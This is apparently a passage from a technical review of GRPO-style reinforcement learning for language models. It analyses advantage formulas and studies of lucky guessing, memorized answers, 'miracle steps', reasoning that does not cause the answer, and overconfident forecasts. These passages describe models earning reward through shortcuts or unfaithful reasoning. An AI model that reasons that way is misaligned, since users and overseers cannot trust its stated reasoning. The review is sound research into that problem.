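Bounded answers are more common among the easiest problems (69 percent) than among the hardest (46 percent), so Wang and colleagues infer that guessing distorts early training most. But easy problems are also the ones a model can solve by reasoning. If p_r is 0.7, guesses make up only 2 percent of correct responses, even when the answer is a small whole number.

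Their remaining case is search agents. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write search queries, read the results and search again if necessary before answering. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference exactly. Wang and colleagues point out that many paths can lead to the same answer, including paths with redundant or invalid searches, and that GRPO gives all the successful paths in a group equal weight. They count the paths with redundant or invalid searches toward p_g, but a model that wastes a search may still have found the answer in what it read rather than guessed it. They do not measure how often search agents guess, and a blind guess would seldom match a free-text answer exactly.

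### Failed guesses count too

The spurious-advantage argument is based only on the guesses that succeed and omits the ones that fail. In any group, the net update favors the behavior with the higher acceptance rate, so an accepted guess reinforces guessing only if guesses were accepted more often than the alternative. The table shows four groups of 16 on a four-option question.

| What the group contains | Correct by reasoning | Correct by guessing | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Total credit to guessing |
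|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better method | 2 of 2 | 3 of 14 | +1.48 | −0.67 | −2.97 |
| Only guesses | – | 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| A worse method | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +3.02 |
| A memorized answer | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | +0.67 | −1.48 | +3.24 |

In the first group, the three lucky guesses have a total advantage of +4.45 and the eleven failed guesses have −7.42, so guesses have a negative total. This is typical for the question with p_r = 0.1. Without the standard-deviation division, a guess on that question has an average advantage of −0.07 and a reasoned success has +0.63, even though most correct responses are guesses.

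When a group contains only guesses, guessing overall neither gains nor loses credit, because there are no reasoned responses to compare it with. This happens more often in small groups. On the same question, 18 percent of groups of 16 are mixed but contain no reasoned success, compared with 39 percent of groups of 8 and 45 percent of groups of 4. In a group of only guesses, credit shifts from the wrong options to the correct one. If C is correct and four of 16 responses chose it, those four gain 6.93 in total and the other twelve lose the same amount. Over many questions, this creates no lasting preference for C as long as each letter is correct equally often.

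In the third group, guessing gains because the derivations did worse. If they did worse through bad luck, later groups will reverse the gain. But if the derivation usually leads to a tempting wrong option and succeeds less than a quarter of the time, guessing is the better method on that question, and more samples will make training favor it more reliably.

Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, tested whether training on multiple-choice questions makes reasoning worse. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with Dr. GRPO on AQuA, a set of five-option mathematics questions, using groups of 32, and had a judge model assess the reasoning behind the correct answers. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from 47.0 to 63.7 percent, as we would expect if failed guesses outweigh lucky ones.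 On a four-option version of MATH, which they used only for testing, accuracy rose from 45.1 to 62.5 percent, but that share rose only from 45.7 to 46.3 percent.

They also confirmed that when few of the 32 responses to a question were correct, often none of the correct ones had sound reasoning. To correct for this, they multiply every advantage in a group by the estimated probability that the model's true success rate on the question is better than chance. With four answer options, a group with one correct response keeps 5 percent of its weight if it has 16 responses, 30 percent if it has 8 and 63 percent if it has 4, because a small group gives little evidence of whether the model is guessing.

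With this weighting, the share of sound reasoning reached 65.0 percent on AQuA and 50.0 percent on MATH, averaged over three seeds. The AQuA gain is small next to the variation between seeds, though the overall improvement was significant in a test across all the datasets. The benefit grew with the number of responses per question. However, the weighted model was less likely to produce at least one correct answer in four attempts.

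The weighting does the opposite of HA-DW, which increases the credit for rare successes. Both can be reasonable, because a rare success on an open-ended problem usually comes from reasoning, while a success on a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly less often than chance usually doesn't.

### When the model remembers the answer

The letter preferences learned from all-guess groups cancel across different questions but build up when the same question repeats. Suppose the model starts by choosing each of four letters equally often, and C is correct. In the simple model with one adjustable number per letter and a learning rate of 1, a group of 16 raises the probability of C from 25 to 37 percent. If later groups match the model's current probabilities, C reaches about 69 percent after three visits to the question. When working the problem out succeeds less often than answering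 from memory, as in the last row of the table, training pushes the model away from working it out.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found signs of this when they trained models on eight mathematics problems, repeated throughout the run. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model came close to its maximum training reward by step 55, but its reasoning, as graded by a judge model, often did not support its correct answers. By that point its score on MATH-500 had risen by 10.8 points. A Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining took 302 steps to reach its maximum reward and gained 29.7 points.

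In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 90 percent of the reference answers in a set of 2,048 problems with wrong ones. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost as fast as it did with the correct answers, which suggests that the model was learning answers more than methods. But the wrong answers were the ones the model gave most often, so they were easier to learn than arbitrary ones.

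A model can memorize one problem without damaging its other answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a run that sampled 1,024 responses to a single problem at every step. After about 1,400 steps, or more than a million responses, the model's reasoning on that problem became long, unintelligible text in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation, but its responses to test questions remained normal and accurate.

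Evidence from larger training sets is less clear. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH for 20 passes with groups of 8. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, while accuracy on separate problems stayed near 72 percent. This gap would appear if the model had memorized answers, but also if its methods had become more reliable only on the training problems.

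### SignBalance

Wang and colleagues propose an alternative to the GRPO advantage, SignBalance, which gives every accepted response the same weight:

- accepted: +1
- rejected: −k/(G − k)

They describe the size of these advantages as independent of the group's composition, but this is true only of accepted responses. In a group of 16, the penalty on a rejected response is 0.07 when one response is accepted, 1 when eight are accepted and 15 when fifteen are accepted. GRPO's largest penalty at that group size is 3.87.

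SignBalance also gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a reasoned success in the same group. Its advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by √(k/(G − k)), a positive number that is the same for every response in the group. Any behavior that gains under GRPO therefore also gains under SignBalance, and in the first group in the table above, guessing loses under both.

What changes is the balance between prompts. By the same derivation as before, the weight on ∇p is

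(1 − p^(G − 1)) / (1 − p)

For groups of 16, this is 1.3 at p = 0.25 and 3.9 at p = 0.75, whereas GRPO gives both prompts equal weight. So SignBalance puts relatively less weight on questions the model answers correctly about as often as it would by guessing among four options. But it also puts relatively less weight on hard questions that the model occasionally solves by reasoning, and it shifts training toward questions the model already mostly solves. Focal weighting, which helped preserve rare answers in the previous section, shifts training toward harder questions.

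Wang and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with groups of 16 and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average and four of the individual scores.

| Method | Average of eight | MATH-500 | AQuA | SAT-Math | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.02 | 48.40 | 31.89 | 59.38 | 6.02 |
| GRPO | 34.24 | 56.60 | 29.53 | 65.62 | 6.02 |
| DAPO | 36.27 | 55.40 | 36.22 | 71.88 | 7.23 |
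| SignBalance | 36.61 | 53.60 | 35.43 | 71.88 | 10.84 |

SignBalance has the highest average, 2.4 points above GRPO's, but its MATH-500 score is three points below GRPO's. The scores imply that SignBalance correctly answered four more of 64 SAT-Math questions and four more of 83 AMC questions than GRPO did. Those eight answers account for 1.4 points of its lead in the average.

Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds, and they chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same eight benchmarks. Over GRPO's last 30 checkpoints, accuracy on three of the multiple-choice tests had an average standard deviation of 2.7 points. SignBalance stayed ahead for hundreds of steps, so its lead is unlikely to come from a lucky checkpoint, but it could still come from a lucky run.

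Even if the gain is real, less reward for guessing probably doesn't explain it. DAPO keeps GRPO's count-dependent advantages, including the 3.87, and still scores almost as well as SignBalance. The models also trained on MATH, where under 1 percent of answers come from a short list, so they had little chance to learn to guess letters. In both sample responses that Wang and colleagues print, the GRPO model derives the right answer and then picks the wrong letter, which looks more like trouble with an unfamiliar format than guessing.

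Their ablation also gives some evidence against their explanation. Giving every accepted response +1 and every rejected one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, raised GRPO's average from 34.24 to 35.09. Adding the penalty that depends on the group's composition raised it to 36.61. With a 3-billion-parameter model and mostly open-answer benchmarks, SignBalance averaged 43.78 against GRPO's 42.80.

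For search agents, Wang and colleagues report an average of 37.80 percent on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.00 for Search-R1 and 36.44 for the best other system. They compare their method only with other published systems, some of which use different rewards, and not with a matching GRPO run. One benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, accounts for 1.3 of the 1.8 points gained over Search-R1. Results in this setting can also depend on when training stops. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) uses GRPO with groups of 5 and, when a run becomes unstable, takes the last checkpoint before collapse.

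### The number and quality of wrong options

Changing the questions is a more direct way to test the effect of guessing. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 8,004 ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and removed wrong options to make easier versions. They trained two models on each version, with groups of 8 and a leave-one-out baseline. The table shows the models' accuracy on separate ten-option questions.

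| Training questions | Chance of a lucky guess | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 options | 10% | 58.6 | 50.1 |
| 2 options, most tempting wrong option | 50% | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| 2 options, random wrong option | 50% | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| 2 options, least tempting wrong option | 50% | 49.4 | 39.9 |

Much of the apparent harm from training with two options here comes from the mismatch with the test. On two-option questions, training with two options beat training with ten by 3.3 points for Llama and 8.9 for Qwen. Averaged over tests with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options, Qwen scored 58.9 after training with two options and 58.8 after training with ten, while Llama scored 63.1 and 65.8. Raising the chance of a lucky guess fivefold therefore did limited damage, which fits the argument that failed guesses offset lucky ones.

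However, training with two options made both models choose A and B too often on ten-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. A and B were the only letters that had earned a reward in training.

The choice of wrong option affected accuracy even when a blind guess still had a 50 percent chance of being right. Guo and colleagues measured how tempting each wrong option was by how often the model chose it when it answered incorrectly. Keeping the least tempting wrong option instead of the most tempting one lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for Llama and 7.1 for Qwen. An obviously wrong option lets the model find the answer by elimination. Unlike blind guessing, elimination succeeds nearly every time, so training doesn't favor a full derivation over it. The model also soon answered many of these questions correctly in every sample, which produces silent groups, and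 its responses became shorter.

Using more wrong options, or stronger ones, also reduced the number of correct answers with flawed reasoning, a much broader problem than guessing. A judge model assessed the responses, and people checked its verdicts. Going from two options to ten cut the rate from 24.1 to 9.5 percent. In a separate comparison on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, replacing weak wrong options with stronger ones cut it from 26.0 to 11.0 percent.

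To produce more convincing wrong options, Guo and colleagues had a language model write new ones over seven rounds and kept those that more often misled the model being trained. This process can accidentally create a second correct answer, such as "thiamine" next to "vitamin B1". For 4.4 percent of the questions they examined, the language model proposed at least one option equivalent to the correct answer, which a separate check then removed.

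| Training on MedQA | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original options | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Best version without options | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| Stronger wrong options | 42.6 | 51.9 |

Training on the stronger options raised the average score across five medical benchmarks by 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, compared with training on the original options. The larger gains that Guo and colleagues emphasize, 3.2 and 3.3 points, are over the untrained models. Training on the stronger options also worked better than removing the options and asking for a short answer, a common way to prevent guessing.

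Guo and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three seeds, and the scores with stronger options varied by about a quarter of a point. But the baseline scores, 39.3 and 48.6, match those of the untrained models, not the models trained on the original options, so the repeats do not confirm the smaller margins. A law experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model does compare training on the original options with training on stronger ones, over three seeds. Accuracy was 68.3 percent with the original options and 71.1 percent with the stronger ones, a difference of about three questions on a test of roughly 100.

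## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning on questions that are not multiple choice. One 2024 AIME problem asks for the largest number that is less than the squared length of diagonal BD for every rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on a given hyperbola. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduce an answer that Qwen2.5-32B gave before any reinforcement learning. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would have led to 960. It then misplaced a corner of the square, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

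When a checker grades only the final answer, a response that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning gets a reward of 1 and the same advantage as any sound solution in its group. As with guessing, faulty reasoning loses credit only if it leads to wrong answers more often than sound reasoning does.

Suppose four of the eight attempts in a group use a sound method and four use a flawed one. If the checker accepts all four flawed attempts but rejects two of the sound ones because of slips, the flawed attempts receive a total advantage of 2.31 and the sound ones a total of -2.31.

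### The argument that training favors sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that group-relative training favors sound reasoning even though the reward does not depend on it. Their main premise is that responses with sound reasoning reach correct answers at a higher rate (α) than other responses do (β). They expect this because pretraining on large amounts of text gives a model a strong sense of logic. They also assume that the group is mixed and large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their true values.

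The rest is arithmetic. If a share q of the responses reason soundly, the mean reward is qα + (1 − q)β. Subtracting this from each success rate and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the average advantages:

- sound reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ
- unsound reasoning: −q(α − β)/σ

The average advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning whenever the success rate of sound reasoning, α, exceeds that of unsound reasoning, β. For example, if 30 percent of responses use sound reasoning, and the success rates are 80 percent for sound reasoning and 20 percent for unsound, the average advantages are +0.87 and −0.37. Unsound reasoning still produces 37 percent of the correct answers, so a high rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers does not by itself mean that training reinforces it.

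The argument also holds for small groups. As shown earlier, if silent groups count as zeros, average credit favors the more successful behavior at any group size of two or more. In the example, the more successful behavior averages +0.80 and the other −0.34 in groups of eight, compared with +0.42 and −0.18 in pairs.

Wen and colleagues define sound reasoning as logically accurate and complete. Such reasoning should nearly always end in the right answer, so the assumption that α exceeds β is safer than it looks. It is also less informative, because the definition counts a good method spoiled by an arithmetic slip as unsound. The theorem therefore does not show that training favors a good but error-prone method over a reliable shortcut.

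β is an average over all unsound reasoning, so it can be low even when one shortcut works well. Suppose 40 percent of responses reason soundly and succeed 95 percent of the time, 10 percent use a shortcut that succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the other 50 percent make mistakes and succeed 5 percent of the time. Unsound reasoning as a whole succeeds only 19 percent of the time, so the premise holds. But the overall success rate is 49.5 percent, so before any division a shortcut response has an average advantage of about +0.41, nearly as much as the +0.46 for sound reasoning.

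Training would soon remove the other mistakes. If sound reasoning and the shortcut kept their four-to-one ratio, the model would then succeed 94 percent of the time, and 61 percent of groups of eight would provide no training signal. The shortcut would be only five percentage points less accurate than sound reasoning, so training would remove it slowly.

The premise can also fail for individual steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyzes theoretically how a reward for the final answer affects earlier steps. It finds that training can settle on a suboptimal solution if the starting model is poor. In such a model, a correct intermediate step too rarely leads to a correct final answer, because later steps go wrong.

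### When the shortcut is as accurate as the sound method

If α equals β, both average advantages are zero, but the model can still drift toward the shortcut by chance. If both methods always succeed, every advantage is zero and the mix of methods does not change. If the shortcut succeeds more often, training favors it. Wen and colleagues accept that training could reinforce incorrect reasoning in such cases, and suggest adding human feedback or examples from other models.

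A flaw should therefore survive longer the more often it leads to a right answer. The two errors that produced 480 would rarely cancel on another problem. The assumption that the most symmetrical shape has the largest area is often right in contest problems. A remembered answer works every time the same question comes up.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted flawed positives into six types. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward, and four annotators then examined 680 of its responses to 170 mathematics problems.

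| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
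| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. An unchecked division may be a gap in the write-up of a good solution, but a miracle step leaves the answer unsupported.

To find where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other flaws. The researchers think the model partly remembers answers from pretraining, but they call the evidence correlational. The comparison also includes few miracle steps, and a correct answer could be among the 64 without having been memorized.

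### How many correct answers rest on flawed reasoning

In a human check by Mang and colleagues, 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 correct answers (38 percent) had a flaw in their reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 percent of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, before its own training began. The problems came from DAPO's mathematics set, and Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning.

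The two estimates measure slightly different things. Mang and colleagues told their automatic judge to ignore errors that the model later corrects. Ding and colleagues count a correct answer as flawed if any step is invalid, and suggest that heavy reliance on self-correction can also be a flaw.

Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Human annotators found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25, though they found o4-mini's solutions too brief to assess easily. The rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because these were chosen to expose the problem.

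Evidence is mixed on whether the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning falls during training. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose steadily but this share stayed near 30 percent. When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO recipe and groups of 16, the share fell from the first steps, though slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

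Both results could reflect the same process. Ding and colleagues found that flawed reasoning is most common on questions a model rarely solves. As training makes the reasoning on easy questions sounder, the model also starts to solve harder questions, and flawed solutions to those may keep the overall share of flawed solutions constant. The two teams also used different models and judges, which may account for some of the difference.

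Wen and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence, using a version of pass@k that counts a response only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version, sampling up to 1,024 responses per problem. On ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with the trained model and sometimes passed it as k grew. When correct answers with flawed reasoning did not count, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The difference was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on a fifth benchmark with many physics problems.

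These results depend on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which judged each solution three times. The advantage on the AIME remained even when a solution had to pass all three times. But the judge was told to treat missing steps as errors, so it could fail a brief, valid solution, which may disadvantage the untrained model. Wen and colleagues checked the verdicts by hand only on some of the hardest problems.

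Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives help early in training and hinder it later. In a preliminary experiment, they gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model's AIME score rose more slowly at first but ended higher than with the ordinary reward. Early in training the model produces few fully sound solutions, so rejecting the flawed ones leaves little to reinforce. The judge may also be partly responsible for the slow start, since about 15 percent of the solutions it flagged as flawed in a separate test were sound.

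### When the written reasoning doesn't matter

A sound derivation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at each token and made the model answer immediately. The score is high if removing part of the reasoning substantially changes the probability of the final answer. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked gpt-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. A response scores 1 if the two attempts agree.

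Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 puzzle, mathematics and text-manipulation tasks, using 20,000 examples per task and groups of eight responses. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

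Yu and colleagues then trained separate models to answer without any reasoning. The models that wrote out their reasoning were about 5 points less accurate on average than those that answered directly on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. When a model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts to reason, sound and unsound reasoning succeed equally often, so training cannot reinforce one over the other at any group size.

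On the hardest problems in MATH, where reasoning is more useful, the same training raised accuracy from 11 to 56 percent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Neither causal importance nor sufficiency measures whether the reasoning is correct, because a model can depend on a false step and a reader can follow that step to the same answer.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in the solutions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. Across 13 checkpoints, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, but the errors became no easier to detect. This suggests that the model can improve without representing mistakes more clearly, although the gain in accuracy was small and the experiment covers one model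 and one task.

### What small groups might add

None of these studies varied the group size, so any link between small groups and flawed reasoning is an inference from the formulas. Ding and colleagues reduced DAPO's groups from 16 to 8 to save time, but did so for both methods they compared. Mang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt but trained with PPO, which takes its baseline from a critic instead of the group.

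Group size may have its clearest effect on questions where sound reasoning is rare. If 5 percent of responses use sound reasoning, 66 percent of groups of eight contain no sound response, compared with 44 percent of groups of 16 and 4 percent of groups of 64. In a group without one, a response that reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning can gain only at the expense of other flawed responses. Sound reasoning still has the advantage when averaged over all groups, but a flawed method could become common by chance early in training, before the model has sampled many sound solutions to compare it with.

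### Penalizing flawed positives

FAPO, the method Ding and colleagues propose, keeps the rewards of +1 for a sound solution and −1 for a wrong answer but gives a flawed positive 0. Training then encourages flawed positives when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, because the group mean is below zero, and discourages them once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight.

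| Group | Method | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed positives, 4 wrong | GRPO | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 sound, 2 flawed positives, 4 wrong | FAPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed positives, 2 wrong | GRPO | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed positives, 2 wrong | FAPO | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

This switch depends on the responses in the group, so it is noisy when groups are small. If a model's responses to a prompt are 40 percent sound, 30 percent flawed positives and 30 percent wrong, FAPO should discourage the flawed positives. But 29 percent of them still get a positive advantage in groups of eight, and about 15 percent do in groups of 64.

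Ding and colleagues trained a small judge, with 4 billion parameters, to find the first error in a solution, using labels from Qwen3-32B. They report that running it added less than 20 percent to the training time. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B after ordinary training and after FAPO. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and Qwen3-32B judged the flaws in reasoning.

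| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share of correct answers, ordinary | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The drop in flaws on the AIME is large, but the judge is the same model that labeled the penalty model's training data. A human check of 20 correct answers per test found flaws in 15 of 60 after ordinary training and 9 of 60 after FAPO. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

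Penalizing flawed positives more harshly worked better in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 32.1 when flawed positives received the full reward of 1, 34.6 at ⅓, 36.8 at 0 and 39.6 at −⅓. Under the harshest setting, flawed positives start to lose credit once there are half as many sound solutions as wrong answers. They may therefore be useful for less time than FAPO's default setting implies.

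Sampling more responses averages out only some of a judge's mistakes. In a test on solutions with known flaws, FAPO's judge found 91 percent of the flawed positives, but about one in eight of the solutions it flagged were sound. Several other judges flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions. A penalty based on such a judge would consistently teach the model to simplify fractions, however many responses the program sampled.

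*ContextRL* (2026), a method for questions about images, also uses a reviewer that can give a correct answer a negative score. In one example, the reviewer caught an error in a model's reasoning even though the model had picked the right option in a question about magnets. The model misread the picture, mistook two facing south poles for a north pole facing a south pole, and concluded that the magnets attract each other.

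### Scoring the whole solution

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with scores based on marking schemes. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to write a ten-point scheme for each of about 9,000 problems, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions against these schemes. They compared training on these scores with training on final answers alone.

On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts, as judged by Gemini, rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent, or about 11 more of the 30 problems. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in irrelevant errors to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to make mistakes.

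The human check found a smaller improvement. People found flaws in 153 of 457 correct answers (33 percent) from the model trained on marking schemes, compared with 38 percent for the outcome-trained model. Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, mostly because the model trained on marking schemes answered more questions correctly. The counts of miracle steps and irrelevant errors, by contrast, exclude solutions to which Gemini gave full marks, so they omit flaws that the marking schemes could not detect.

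Gemini was also stricter than the human annotators. It flagged 93 of the 555 solutions that the annotators considered sound and missed 9 of the 304 they considered flawed. It was about equally strict with both models, so its strictness probably does not explain the difference between them. But the scoring model learned from Gemini's marks, and its scores stay fixed while the model in training changes. A valid method that Gemini undervalues would therefore keep losing credit.

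With GRPO, graded scores would also bring back the problem described earlier, in which dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If seven solutions in a group of eight got the same score and the other got one point less, the lower-scored solution would get the same penalty as the only wrong answer in a group of that size. The experiment used PPO, so it did not test this.

Rewarding individual steps can also change which steps a model writes down. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to skip steps it was uncertain about, which made its reasoning harder to follow.

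Yu and colleagues added either of their measures to the outcome reward. Both measures rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. In case the model was simply restating the question, they also scored the reasoning with paraphrases of the question removed, and the improvement remained. They cut the group size from eight to four in the runs that called another model to judge sufficiency, because those calls take a lot of compute.

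For tasks the model could barely solve, a better approach was to show it good reasoning before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where its reasoning had almost no causal importance or sufficiency, the model was first trained to imitate 64 worked solutions from o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved.

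Programming sometimes allows a check on intermediate steps without a fallible judge. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), a method for training models to predict what code does, compares the intermediate values a model predicts with those from a real run of the program. An earlier model trained only on final results predicted 85.6 percent of the outputs correctly but only 63.5 percent of the intermediate values. With rewards for individual steps, the figures were 91.6 and 80.7 percent. Most written arguments cannot be checked this way, because no program can run them to find the correct intermediate steps.

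## Overconfidence on questions with random outcomes

Some questions have random outcomes, as in the gene experiments mentioned earlier, so a checker cannot mark the final answer right or wrong. A common way to train on such questions is to have the model state a probability and reward it according to the one recorded outcome. Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation then drives the stated probabilities toward 0 or 100 percent. This error persists over many updates, and larger groups do not remove it.

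### A graded reward from a yes-or-no outcome

Let p be the true probability that an event occurs and q the probability stated in a response. The reward is log q if the event occurs and log(1 − q) if it does not, so it varies with q even though the outcome is binary. For example, a forecast of 90 percent earns −0.11 if the event occurs and −2.30 if it does not.

The log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when q equals p. A model that maximized this reward would be calibrated, meaning that events it gave a 70 percent chance would happen 70 percent of the time.

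All responses in a group face the same outcome. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the model's rewards when the event occurs, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities when it does not. The true advantage of stating q is

A(q) = p × (log q − μ₁) + (1 − p) × (log(1 − q) − μ₀)

Subtracting the group mean alone gives (G − 1)/G times A(q) on average, the same harmless factor as with binary rewards. With the division, the average is approximately

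p × (log q − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (log(1 − q) − μ₀)/σ₀

The division would only change the scale if σ₁ and σ₀ were equal, but they usually differ, by an amount that depends on the model's current prediction.

### How the drift feeds itself

Suppose the true probability is 70 percent and a group of eight contains four forecasts of 70 percent and four of 90 percent.

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, undivided | Advantage of 90%, divided |
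|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurs (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event does not occur (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

When the event does not occur, the bolder forecast loses more than four times as much as it gains when the event occurs. Honest forecasts score best on average because of that difference, and dividing by σ removes it. Here σ₁ is 0.13 and σ₀ is 0.55, so training rewards forecasts as if the event had a probability of 91 percent.

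The distortion then grows. When all forecasts lie close to some value m, σ₁ is proportional to 1/m and σ₀ to 1/(1 − m), because those are the slopes of the two logarithms. Dividing by them gives a distorted target whose odds are

p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − m)

When p is 70 percent and the forecasts cluster around 70 percent, the target is 84.5 percent. Once the forecasts reach 84.5 percent, the target rises to 92.7 percent, and once they reach that, it rises to 96.7 percent. The target is always above the current forecast if p is above one half and below it if p is below one half, so the forecasts keep drifting until they reach the most extreme probability the model can state.

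Switching to another smooth proper scoring rule does not help, because for every such rule the slopes of the two rewards at q have the ratio (1 − q) to q, which leads to the same target. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern with the Brier reward, the negative squared error of the forecast, and suspected that it held more generally. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five such rules as rewards, and all five would produce this drift if training kept the division.

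### The two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers to choose one of 99 probabilities for each category.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on the gene task, using data from a large experiment in which biologists suppressed genes in human cells. The model output a probability of a strong effect, from 1 to 99 percent. Each batch had 512 questions with four responses each, and they tested the model on genes absent from training.

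Expected calibration error sorts forecasts into ten bins, compares the average forecast in each bin with how often the event occurred, and averages the gaps. For accuracy, a forecast counts as right if it falls on the correct side of 50 percent.

| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
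| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

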